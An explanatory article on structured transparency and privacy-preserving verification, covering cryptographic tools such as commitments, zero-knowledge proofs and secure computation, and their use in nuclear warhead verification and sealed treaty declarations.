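# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving verification of dangerous activity

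## Checking one fact without learning anything else

Structured transparency means controlling a flow of information so that specified parties learn only specified facts and use them only for specified purposes. Its advocates propose it for cases in which one side must show that it is not preparing a catastrophe but has legitimate secrets to protect. Examples include a state with nuclear warheads, a company that sells synthetic DNA, and a laboratory that trains a powerful AI model. The party that holds the secret and undergoes the check is the host, and the party that needs convincing is the inspector.

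In a talk on the future of surveillance, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel (2018) explained the idea with the example of a police officer checking a bag that may contain a bomb. An officer with no equipment can either open the bag and see everything else inside, some of it perhaps personal, or leave it shut and learn nothing about the bomb. An officer with a bomb-sniffing dog opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never errs, the officer learns whether there is a bomb and nothing more about the owner.

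Real dogs make mistakes, and each false bark takes some privacy from an innocent person. Many people lose privacy this way when the thing sought is rare. If one bag in a million holds a bomb and the dog barks wrongly at one harmless bag in a hundred, the officer will open about 10,000 harmless bags for every one that holds a bomb.

Garfinkel used the bag to illustrate a trade-off between privacy and security: the more a government respects people's privacy, the less it can apparently do for their safety. He described another between accountability and security. Police follow some procedure when they pick people out for a search, and the public may want to know whether officers keep to it, whether it discriminates and how often it is right. Governments often reply that anyone who knows the details can get around them. The dog eases this trade-off as well, because the owner of the bag can see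 that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked. (The check has a gap. An officer could train the dog to bark at a hidden signal, and the owner would hear a real bark with a false cause.)

Garfinkel thought it implausible to deny the trade-offs, but complained that people spend their effort managing them when they could look for techniques that make them milder. He also had reason to expect the pressure for surveillance to grow. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, he argued, a society would probably need very pervasive surveillance to prevent its use, and some future technology, perhaps in synthetic biology, might come close to creating that situation. At the end of the talk, he extended the argument to arms agreements. Monitoring can expose details of weapons systems or the intellectual property of private laboratories, so less revealing methods might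 allow states to reach agreements they now avoid.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested the name "structured transparency." He mentioned it only in passing in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), a talk on how great abundance could reduce conflict. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and several others set out a general framework in 2020 and revised it in 2024. The practice is older, and in *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites and factories, with limits on how often they came and what they could see, and exposed the contents of their missile silos to satellites.

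### Why sharing information goes wrong

The framework starts from the "copy problem". Once a recipient has a copy of information, the sender has no technical control over what happens to it. Nobody has solved this, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of parties. If *n* parties each share data with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) transfers to worry about, or 90 among ten parties. It is therefore more practical to avoid handing over the copy, but several other problems make that hard.

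The bundling problem is that the fact the inspector needs usually comes attached to other facts that the host wants to keep private. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, give the example of a driver's licence in a bar. The barman needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but the card also shows height, eye colour and other details. The customer cannot show the date of birth alone, since the barman relies on the rest of the card to confirm that the date belongs to the customer.

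Bluemke and colleagues also describe an edit problem, in which the recipient cannot tell whether the party that stores the information changed it before sending it on. This matters a great deal in arms control, where that party is the one under suspicion.

The traditional remedy is a trusted third party that looks at everything and passes on only what the others need. But the third party then knows more than anyone else, so someone has to oversee it, and someone else has to oversee that overseer. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem"; the 2024 revision of the framework uses the term "recursive enforcement problem".

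### Five components in one inspection

The framework divides a well-designed flow of information into five components, all of which can be illustrated with a hypothetical inspection. Suppose a treaty bans a nerve agent, and a chemical plant in a member state makes a pesticide from some of the same ingredients. Sensors in the plant record the temperature, pressure and flow in every reactor. An inspector could use those records to tell whether the plant had made the agent, but could also learn the company's manufacturing process, which its competitors would like to have.

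Input privacy is the ability to process information without gaining readable access to it. In the plant, this means a computer program searches the records for the nerve agent's signature without the inspector or anyone else outside the company seeing any of the readings.

Output privacy concerns what someone can work out from the answer. A single yes or no reveals little, but an inspector who may ask whether a reactor went above 140 degrees, then 141, then 142, can soon work out the recipe. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one value among a million. The main mathematical tool here is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published result so that the presence or absence of any one person's record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. The ε of successive questions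 adds up, so the guarantee becomes too weak to protect anyone if the system answers too many. Differential privacy suits statistics about large populations but does less for the inspection of a single plant, where the inspector needs to learn about the individual case. Two simpler measures that Drexler lists are likely to matter more there: limiting the number of queries and filtering which ones the system accepts.

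Input verification lets the inspector check that the data come from the right source and have not been altered. Without it, the company could feed the program last year's records or those of a different plant. If each sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic key, the inspector can check that the readings came from those sensors in the agreed months. Bluemke and colleagues stress that such methods can confirm one attribute and hide the rest, which a driver's licence cannot do. But the inspector cannot tell from a signature whether someone has moved the sensor to another pipe.

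Output verification lets the inspector check how the records were processed. Without it, the company could run a program that prints "no nerve agent" whatever the records contain, much as the officer could train the dog to bark on command. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the agreed program ran in full on the verified records. If this evidence can be checked without access to the data, it also reduces the recursive enforcement problem, because an outsider can audit the auditor and learn only the result of the audit.

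Flow governance is the set of rules and keys that control who can change the question or how the answer is used. A program that looks for nerve agent today could be changed tomorrow to look for the names of the plant's customers. If changing it requires one key from the host and another from the inspector, neither can change it alone. The other four components don't protect against a bad purpose, because a system can be private and verifiable at every step and still serve someone who wants to manipulate the people whose data it processes.

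Some flows of information don't need all five. When an electricity company analyses household meters to save energy, people have little reason to falsify the readings, so the designers can largely leave out verification. In an arms inspection, the host may have strong reasons to cheat. Input and output verification are then essential, but they tend to conflict with input privacy because the easiest way to check a record is to read it.

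### The tools and what they assume

A commitment is a sealed digital record that hides its content and that nobody can alter before it is opened. Most commitments use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. To commit to its monthly output, the plant joins the figure to a long random number, computes the fingerprint of the result and gives that fingerprint to the inspector. Later the plant reveals the figure and the random number, and the inspector recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches. Without the random number, an inspector who knew that the output was a whole number between 0 and 500 tonnes could find it in at most 501 attempts. As the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) explains, a sender can also sign a fingerprint with a private key, which shows who sent the message and that it arrived unaltered, and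 a trusted time server can add a signed date. All this assumes that nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint and that the keys stay secret. It does not require the plant to be honest, but the plant can commit to a false figure as easily as to a true one.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the inspector that a statement is true and gives away nothing beyond its truth. Suppose that a host claims that two sealed flasks hold different chemicals, and refuses to say which chemicals they are. To the inspector the flasks look identical. The inspector takes them behind a screen, tosses a coin, and either swaps them or leaves them as they were. The host then tests the flasks in private and announces whether the inspector swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

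- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest host convinces an honest inspector. Here the host can tell the flasks apart and answers correctly every time.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating host fails except with some tiny probability. With the same chemical in both flasks the host can only guess, and the chance of twenty lucky guesses is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.
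- Zero knowledge: the inspector sees nothing that the inspector could not have produced alone. The inspector tossed the coin, and so already knows what each answer will be if the claim is true.

Such a proof can break if either the host or the inspector cheats, so protocols for real use need safeguards against both. A host who had scratched one of the flasks could give twenty correct answers even if both held the same liquid. An inspector who slipped in a third flask might learn from the answers which of the originals it resembled.

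*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) dates zero-knowledge proofs to 1985 and says that most of them concern mathematical statements. Later versions are short and need no back-and-forth, and since about 2012 researchers have also designed physical ones for objects such as nuclear warheads. The digital kind usually relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A digital proof about a file of sensor readings establishes a fact about the file, and input verification is needed to check that the file describes the plant. The technique fits well when the statement is about a procedure, and this use bears directly on the trade-off between accountability and security. In his talk, Garfinkel cited 2016 work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove that it still follows the procedure the public approved, and that the procedure has certain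 fairness properties, without publishing the details.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose three states want to know how many missiles they have in total, but none will reveal its own number. Each state splits its number into three random-looking shares, chosen so that the last three digits of their sum give the number. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the other states.

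| | True number | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 120 | 417 | 866 | 837 |
| State B | 75 | 302 | 190 | 583 |
| State C | 240 | 951 | 608 | 681 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 435 | 670 | 664 | 101 |

Each state then adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that sum. The published sums, 670, 664 and 101, add up to 1,435, and the last three digits give the correct total of 435. State A received the number 302 from State B, which is compatible with any stock B might have. More elaborate versions can carry out any computation.

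The example also shows two problems that the method does not solve. If A and B share their numbers, they can subtract them from the total and obtain C's. This is a failure of output privacy, caused by the choice of question, because the total reveals C's number to anyone who knows the other two. State C could also have entered 40 when it had 240, and the calculation would not have exposed the false entry. In general, the parties must assume that not too many of them will collude, and they need some other way to check what each one enters.

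Inefficiency is a further obstacle. Bluemke and colleagues note that secure multiparty computation requires the parties to exchange a large volume of messages, while homomorphic encryption, a related technique that computes directly on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Garfinkel listed this inefficiency among the main limits on the whole family of methods, and thought it too early to predict that any of them would transform society as earlier cryptography had. Both assessments are several years old, and Bluemke and colleagues already described the field as maturing quickly.

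Federated analysis is a simpler method in which the inspector sends a question to the host's machines and receives only the answer. The data never leave those machines, so the inspector has no copy that could leak. Bluemke and colleagues describe a plan of this kind under the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. Outside researchers were to use a software library called PySyft to audit the companies' recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see. The inspector has to assume that the host runs the question faithfully on the real data, and the host has to assume that the answers can't be combined to reconstruct the data. In its basic form, the method also shows the question to the host, which is a serious drawback if the inspector has secrets too.

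A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. De Saint Guilhem points out in *COED Technologies* that companies that hand their data to a cloud provider must trust it to perform the computation honestly and not look at the data. An enclave addresses this problem by taking in the data in encrypted form and running the program inside the seal. As evidence, the hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, a process called attestation. Enclaves usually use far less computing time than purely cryptographic methods, which makes them attractive for large tasks.

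This method requires trust in the hardware. If whoever designed the chip, manufactured it, or installed its signing key is dishonest, or if the host finds a way to break the seal, the statement is worthless. Every one of these tools has a root of trust, the party or component that all later checks depend on. For the plant it may be the sensor, and for two rival states it may be a chip that only one of them knows how to make.

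### Declared and undeclared activity

All of these tools work on something the host has put forward, such as a file, a flask or a server. Any inspection has to establish whether the declared activity, meaning what the host has reported to the inspector, is what the host says it is, and whether the host has left anything undeclared. These tools help only with the first question. At the chemical plant, the sensors may be genuine, the program correct and the answer "no nerve agent" true, while a second plant without sensors makes the agent a hundred kilometres away. Likewise, the dog can clear only the bags that people carry past it.

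A stronger proof does not close this gap. A claim about a declared plant concerns a particular object, to which the inspector can apply seals, signatures and tests. The claim that no other plant exists covers everything the host controls, including places the inspector has never heard of. To test it, the inspector needs evidence that does not depend on the host's own account, such as satellite images, trade records or the right to visit a site at short notice. Such evidence tends to cover many people and activities unrelated to weapons, so the trade-off between privacy and security returns and is harder to resolve.

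Undeclared activity is more worrying if the host has a shield, a defence strong enough that outsiders cannot destroy or seize what lies behind it. Drexler linked structured transparency to such defences, which he hoped would give rival states a way out of their arms races. But other states can no longer count on force to stop a weapons plant hidden behind a shield, so they have to find it before it produces anything usable.

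## Confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have concentrated on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to count. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) points out that it counted only strategic warheads in active deployment, 2,893 across both countries in the most recent data exchanges. It left out tactical weapons and all warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would have to examine the warheads themselves to verify a treaty that covered those. No state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead.

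The inspector must be sure that the item is a real warhead, because otherwise the host could dismantle a mock-up and keep the warhead at a secret site. But the inspector must not learn anything about the design, including which isotopes the warhead contains (variants of an element that differ in mass, only some of which can sustain a nuclear explosion), how much of each it contains, and how the parts fit together. Nuclear-armed states fear that a rival could use this information to model their weapons more precisely, or that another country could use it to build its own. Many people also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing these details, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

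### Information barriers

Inspectors can test a warhead in two ways. With the attribute approach, they check a few agreed properties, such as whether the item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach between 1996 and 2002. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) argues that it is vulnerable because once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the host knows exactly which substitutions will pass. With the template approach, inspectors compare the item with a reference item that they already accept as genuine. This is harder to fool, but it requires a detailed radiation measurement, which is itself highly classified.

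The traditional solution for both approaches is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only a pass or a fail, usually as a green or red light. The host needs to establish that the device can't leak the measurement, a process called certification, and the inspector needs to establish that the light reflects a real measurement of the real item, which is called authentication.

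Nobody has shown how to assure the host that an inspection device won't leak secrets while also assuring the inspector that its results can be trusted. Philippe, Barak and Glaser say in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that whether the idea is viable depends on who provides the equipment and who has it last before the inspection. Most projects conclude that the host will in practice provide it. The host can then certify the device fairly easily, but the inspector has to authenticate a machine that the host built, in a building that the host controls. A hidden switch could make the device show a green light, meaning the warhead is genuine, on command. The inspector can't take the device apart afterwards to check, because it has handled secret data. Kowitt and colleagues add that a modern chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small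 for X-ray imaging to reveal an unwanted circuit.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser also consider the reverse arrangement, in which the inspector supplies a single-use barrier. The host runs the inspection inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, commits to the results without releasing them, and then keeps the device and may test it to destruction. If the host finds nothing wrong, it releases the results. A dishonest inspector could still have built the device to test for something else. A green light might then mean that the warhead holds less than four kilograms of plutonium, and a planned sequence of passes and fails could reveal more.

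### The protocol of 2014

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton, with Boaz Barak, then a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They described their method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in *Nature*, after developing it in two conference papers. The first, from 2012, relied on a hypothetical detector that would keep only a few digits of its count. The second, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), replaced that detector with an existing device.

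The device is a bubble detector, a tube of gel full of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet may turn into a visible bubble that stays in place. The detector contains no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Bubbles from successive exposures accumulate, so the host can put some into the detector before the inspection begins.

A beam of neutrons that passes through a warhead onto an array of these detectors produces a radiograph, an image much like a medical X-ray. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons and leave fewer bubbles behind them. The protocol prevents anyone from seeing this image:

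1. The inspector picks one or more warheads at random at a deployment site to serve as reference items. The host brings these and the items for testing, all in sealed containers, to a dismantlement facility, and both sides keep track of them on the way.
2. The two sides agree on a target count, usually the number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the orientations of the container and the detector positions to be used.
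4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add at each position. In private, it preloads two identical sets of detectors with the difference between that number and the target. Each set now holds the negative of the radiograph.
5. The inspector chooses at random which set to put behind the reference item and which behind the test item. The sets stay covered, because anyone who could read a preload could work out the design.
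6. The host exposes both items to the same dose of neutrons.
7. Both sides count the bubbles. If the items match and the host has prepared the detectors honestly, every detector ends up close to the target, and the image is a flat grey.

Suppose one detector has a target of 5,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 3,000. The host therefore preloads 2,000. Neutrons arrive at random, and a count of independent random events with an average of *N* typically varies by about √*N* (Poisson noise), so the final count will be 5,000 give or take about 71. If the host presents a false item that lets through more neutrons and adds 3,300 bubbles, the count will be about 5,300. The excess is a little over four times the expected spread, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large only about once in 45,000 readings.

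A smaller difference would not show up at one detector but can still show up across the array. If the false item added 3,070 bubbles instead of 3,000 at each of 100 positions, no single count would look odd. But the average of the 100 counts would be 70 too high, when it should vary by only about seven.

The preload must also be random. If the host placed exactly 2,000 bubbles in a detector every time, the final count would still average 5,000, but all the randomness would come from the 3,000 bubbles made by neutrons passing through the warhead, and the spread would be about 55 instead of 71. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could measure the spread, square it and get 3,000, the number the host wanted to hide. If the preload is itself random with a mean of 2,000, the squared spread is 2,000 plus 3,000, or 5,000. A different warhead with a preload of 1,000 and an exposure of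 4,000 would give the same average and the same spread. Hosts can make the preload random by creating it with a neutron source.

As with the flasks, the inspector could have produced the result alone, by writing down random counts around 5,000. The host's secrets are protected only if it behaves honestly. A host that presents a false item risks exposing part of its preload, which the authors regard as a further deterrent to cheating.

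### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A flat image proves little by itself, since a host with a false item could prepare a preload to match that item. The inspector's random choice in step 5 makes this unreliable. If both sets of detectors match the genuine reference item, the false item produces an uneven image. If the host prepares one set for each item, it passes only if the inspector pairs each set with the item it matches, which happens half the time. Over five independent rounds, the host's chance of passing every round is 1 in 32, so the inspector catches the host about 97% of the time.

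To reduce the need for repeated measurements, Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest testing many items together. Suppose a host declares 25 warheads and the inspector has one reference item. The host prepares 26 preloads, one for each item, and the inspector assigns them at random. If one warhead is false and one preload is made to match it, the host escapes detection only if the inspector assigns that preload to that warhead. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so the host is caught about 96% of the time.

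A host with 25 false items has the same chance of escaping detection as a host with one. It could prepare 25 false preloads and one genuine one, and would escape if the genuine preload were randomly assigned to the reference item, which has a chance of 1 in 26. A more even mixture would be much riskier for the host. With 13 false items and 13 genuine ones (counting the reference), fewer than one in ten million random assignments would give every item a matching preload. A second round with new preloads and a new random assignment reduces the chance of escape with one or 25 false items to 1 in 676.

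All these figures assume that the measurement can tell the false item from the real one. The 2013 paper tested this in a computer simulation with the British Test Object, a set of concentric rings containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten but no nuclear material. In the simulated fraud, the host replaced the tungsten with lead. The authors set the test so that 5% of genuine items would fail and need another measurement. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1% of the false items. In 2014 they also simulated a subtler fraud, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, about 7% of the total, from one ring.

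### Tests with aluminium, steel and neutrons

Philippe and colleagues at Princeton gave the first physical demonstration in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood to represent a warhead, and fired neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) through it at a row of seven bubble detectors. The target was 1,191 bubbles per detector, summed over ten exposures. They tested a copy of the reference pattern and four false patterns. For each, they added up the squared deviations from the target, scaled by the expected noise. This sum should be about seven for a genuine item, one for each detector.

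| Item tested | Sum of scaled squared deviations | Chance of a sum at least this large from a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The genuine item gave a flat result, the first three false ones failed by a wide margin, and the last was borderline. If inspectors rejected every item with a chance below 1.3%, they would reject about one genuine warhead in 77. The researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

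The experimenters also had to correct for detectors whose sensitivity differed by about 3.7%, and for bubbles that hid others in the photographs used for counting. Some defects also matter for secrecy. If a host bases its preloads on one noisy radiograph, the same error will recur in every inspection, and the inspector could eventually average out the other noise and see it. The host can remedy this by combining many radiographs beforehand. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that preloading works but not how well the method would perform on a warhead.

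### Checking the isotopes

Telling materials apart is a particular problem for this method. The 2013 paper acknowledged that 14 MeV neutrons are about as likely to split uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction, as uranium-235, which can. It predicted that differences in how neutrons multiply in the two materials would help, and suggested additional measurements at lower energies. Glaser and Goldston's 2015 talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, presented simulations of this approach for two plutonium spheres of the same size, one containing 93.7% plutonium-239 and the other 81.2%.

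In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using high-energy X-rays to compare warheads by their isotopes. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at characteristic energies, so the beam leaves the warhead with narrow gaps in its spectrum. It then hits an "encrypting foil" that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil absorbs what remains at those energies and re-emits some of it towards a detector. The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, and the inspector can't separate their effects. If a test item and a reference item give the same readings with the same foil at several random orientations, the inspector accepts them as identical.

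The detector has only one pixel, so each measurement returns a single number rather than an image. Fichtlscherer and colleagues analysed how well this protects the object's shape. A path through material of absorbing thickness *t* lets through a fraction *e*^−*t* of the rays, and the detector in effect averages these fractions over all paths. If every path has a thickness of 1, the reading is 0.37. If half the paths have a thickness of 2 and the other half are empty, the reading is 0.57 even though the amount of material is the same, so a single reading can't reveal the mass.

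Many measurements together can reveal much more. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated 1,030 measurements with 1% noise and used them to reconstruct the layers of simple spheres with one, two or three shells. They made this easier by assuming perfect symmetry and a known centre, and their model left out the foil. The result still matters for a protocol that in principle lets the inspector ask for any orientation. Output privacy fails here as it did with the repeated questions about the reactor's temperature, so a treaty would have to limit the number of measurements.

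Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian published an experimental proof of concept of the X-ray method in 2018. The same year, Hecla and Danagoulian proposed a related scheme based on nuclear resonances, the energies at which an isotope absorbs especially strongly. In 2019, Engel and Danagoulian published a version that used slower neutrons and an encrypting foil, but it needed digital equipment to record a full spectrum, which brought back the problem of authenticating a computer.

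### A barrier with 500 parts

The test that Kowitt and colleagues reported in 2026 addresses this problem with an information barrier simple enough to check by hand. A group from MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built it without software, using about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of the components, and the rest handle timing signals or counts.

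The device measures neutrons' energy by their arrival time. A generator produces neutrons in short pulses, and slower neutrons take longer to travel the two metres to the detector. Uranium-235 absorbs strongly at one energy, and neutrons with that energy arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons only in a window around that time and, in a separate run, in a later window where neither uranium isotope has a resonance. It blocks all other signals, and a row of lights shows the count. The inspector divides the first rate by the second, and the ratio is lower when there is more uranium-235 in the beam.

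The researchers used a thin foil of highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, as the false one. A second uranium foil was the encrypting mask. The enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 and the depleted uranium gave 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of six times the combined uncertainty. The two measurements of the enriched foil, made on different days, agreed.

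This is good evidence that the circuit works, but the fraud was easy to detect because the two samples came from opposite ends of the enrichment range. The researchers expect intermediate cases to give intermediate ratios, given enough counting time. They have not tested plutonium, realistic shapes or a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong arrangement. The neutron generator's output also varied by more than 15% on a single day, and the main result uses data from only two days without this problem.

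Trust in the equipment is also unsettled. The detector, power supply and cables need checking too, and someone could still substitute a bad component during manufacture or shipping. Kowitt and colleagues describe one safeguard, in which the inspector supplies *n* copies of the equipment and the host takes apart all but two, which the parties then use. If the inspector has tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that those are the two left for use is 1 in 45.

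Other groups are still working on the problem. Kowitt and colleagues cite a proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose larger chips are easier to examine, and a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. None of these methods has been used in a treaty inspection.

### The Sandia review

Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, held a tabletop exercise on the Princeton protocol in September 2014. The panel included specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) praised the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors, which they thought could also be useful with other measuring methods, but they concluded that the comparison with cryptography "breaks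 down quickly."

An honest mistake can reveal the secret. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detector in the example above will show its preload of 2,000. The inspector can then subtract this from 5,000 and learn that the warhead would have added 3,000. If the container is slightly out of place, the edges of the parts inside appear in the image. Even an error too small to notice in a single reading can show up when many readings are averaged. A misalignment that adds ten bubbles at one position is lost in the noise of one reading, but the average of 400 readings should vary by only 3.5 bubbles, so the extra ten begin to show.

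Glaser and colleagues had already suggested a partial answer in 2013. The host could shuffle the detectors before the count, so the inspector would see that some counts were wrong without learning which positions they came from. The Sandia panel proposed much the same thing, but wasn't sure that the spread of the shuffled counts would be safe to reveal.

In their 2015 talk, Glaser and Goldston proposed that the parties photograph the detectors and leave the film undeveloped as a commitment. The host would then examine the detectors in private and release them only if they showed no sensitive information. The inspector could then compare them with the photographs. Glaser and Goldston also suggested dividing the detectors between the two sides, so that the host could check its share before the inspector read the inspector's share.

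These measures protect a careless host, but they could also help a cheating one. The panel had warned that the inspector's random choice loses some of its value if the host may withhold results. A cheating host that saw an uneven image could blame a misaligned container and refuse to release the image. The treaty would have to limit the number of refusals, and an honest host with poor equipment might reach that limit.

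The panel also wanted to see the equipment reject a false item, since a system that has accepted every item might not be measuring anything. But a rejection would normally reveal some of the preload, and the panel found no settled way to avoid this. The Princeton protocol offers some indirect assurance. Both sides monitor the neutron dose with their own instruments, and the inspector can test spare detectors beforehand and expose some of the used ones to neutrons again afterwards. These checks show that the source and detectors work, but not that the test can detect the differences that matter in a warhead.

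Measurement time limits how often a test can be repeated. A digital proof can run thousands of rounds in seconds, but the panel estimated that each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and thought that many more than a few dozen per item would be impractical. Testing a whole group of items together takes less time, but tests that fail by chance still need to be repeated.

The panel also noted that a host might fail a test on purpose to keep others uncertain about its arsenal. The report gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who said he had wanted his neighbours to believe that Iraq had nuclear weapons. The panel's other point was that a classic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because anyone else could suspect that the two parties made up the record. In arms control, other states may want proof that the host and the inspector haven't done this.

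### How anyone knows that the reference item is real

The panel's most serious objection is that the protocol shows only that two items match, so it depends on the reference item being genuine. If the reference is a dummy, the protocol will confirm that all the other dummies are good copies. Marleau and colleagues write that every item the host had ever declared might turn out to be equivalent to an empty container. Better detectors don't solve this problem, and the MIT methods share it because they also compare items with a reference.

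Glaser had acknowledged this assumption. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," he said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). His group proposed taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses at random. A state relies on its deployed warheads for deterrence, so each dummy on a missile would weaken its own forces. To have an even chance that a single random pick is a dummy, the host would have to put dummies in half the places the inspector might choose from.

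This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the host's motives and on surprise. The Sandia panel pointed out that a host that expected inspectors to take a warhead from there could install a false one in advance. It suggested picking several warheads at random from a large missile field and using the protocol to compare them with one another. Suppose that one missile in five carries a dummy and the inspector picks five. The chance that all five are dummies is about 1 in 3,000. The chance that all five are real, which would give the inspector good references, is 33%. In the other 67% of cases the sample is mixed, and the comparison should expose the fraud. A host that had put dummies on every missile in the field would still pass, but it would have disarmed that part of its force.

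After the selection, the inspector has to make sure nobody swaps the reference item. The Princeton protocol requires the item to be available at every later comparison, perhaps for as long as the treaty lasts. Each type of warhead would also need its own reference. The host will not let foreign inspectors keep its warheads, so the items would have to stay on its territory under seals and surveillance that both sides trust. The panel asked whether some version of the protocol could compare a warhead with the reference as it was when the treaty began, so that the parties could stop keeping the original, but did not find one.

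## Checking declared stockpiles and searching for undeclared ones

Under a treaty covering whole arsenals, inspectors would need an inventory before they tested any warheads. They would have to know what the host owns and where it is kept, to choose items for testing and to notice if any disappear. Most states are reluctant to provide such a list, as Glaser and Philippe (2017) noted in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. The problem is especially acute for North Korea. American plans for its disarmament asked it to begin by declaring the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons, and the sites where it makes, stores and deploys them. If the talks collapsed after that, North Korea would have given a possible attacker a list of targets.

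### A sealed inventory

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that a state submit its full declaration in sealed form at the start, then open it one entry at a time as inspections and negotiations advance. At the first meeting, North Korean diplomats, for example, would hand over only a string of 256 or 512 bits, which fits on a sheet of paper. That string would commit them to every entry in the inventory.

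An ordinary commitment to the whole inventory would not work, because the host would have to open all of it at once. The escrow uses a hash tree instead, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised. With an inventory of four sites, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The host adds a long random number to each entry and computes its fingerprint. Call the four fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
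2. The host joins *a* and *b* and computes the fingerprint of the pair, *ab*. It does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*.
3. The host joins *ab* and *cd*, computes one last fingerprint, called the root, and publishes only that.
4. To open site D, the host gives the inspector the entry for D with its random number, and the fingerprints *c* and *ab*.
5. The inspector computes *d* from the entry, *cd* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *ab* and *cd*. If the result matches the published root, the entry for D was in the original inventory and nobody has changed it.

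The inspector has learned nothing about A, B or C, because the random numbers make it practically impossible to guess an entry from its fingerprint. The method also works well for long lists, because doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to each opening. For an inventory of 5,000 items, each opening needs 13 fingerprints.

Philippe and colleagues divided a map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres, and gave every square an entry, whether or not it contained a site. Opening one entry takes 18 fingerprints. They expected the country to declare between 100 and 200 sites, so nearly all the entries would be sealed statements that the square is empty.

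Entries can also have layers. The outer layer of a storage site's entry might give the site's type, coordinates and status, while a sealed inner layer gives the number of warheads and missiles and the quantities of uranium and plutonium. The host could open the outer layer early and the inner one just before the inspectors arrive. Each entry includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the host wrote the entry after receiving that number.

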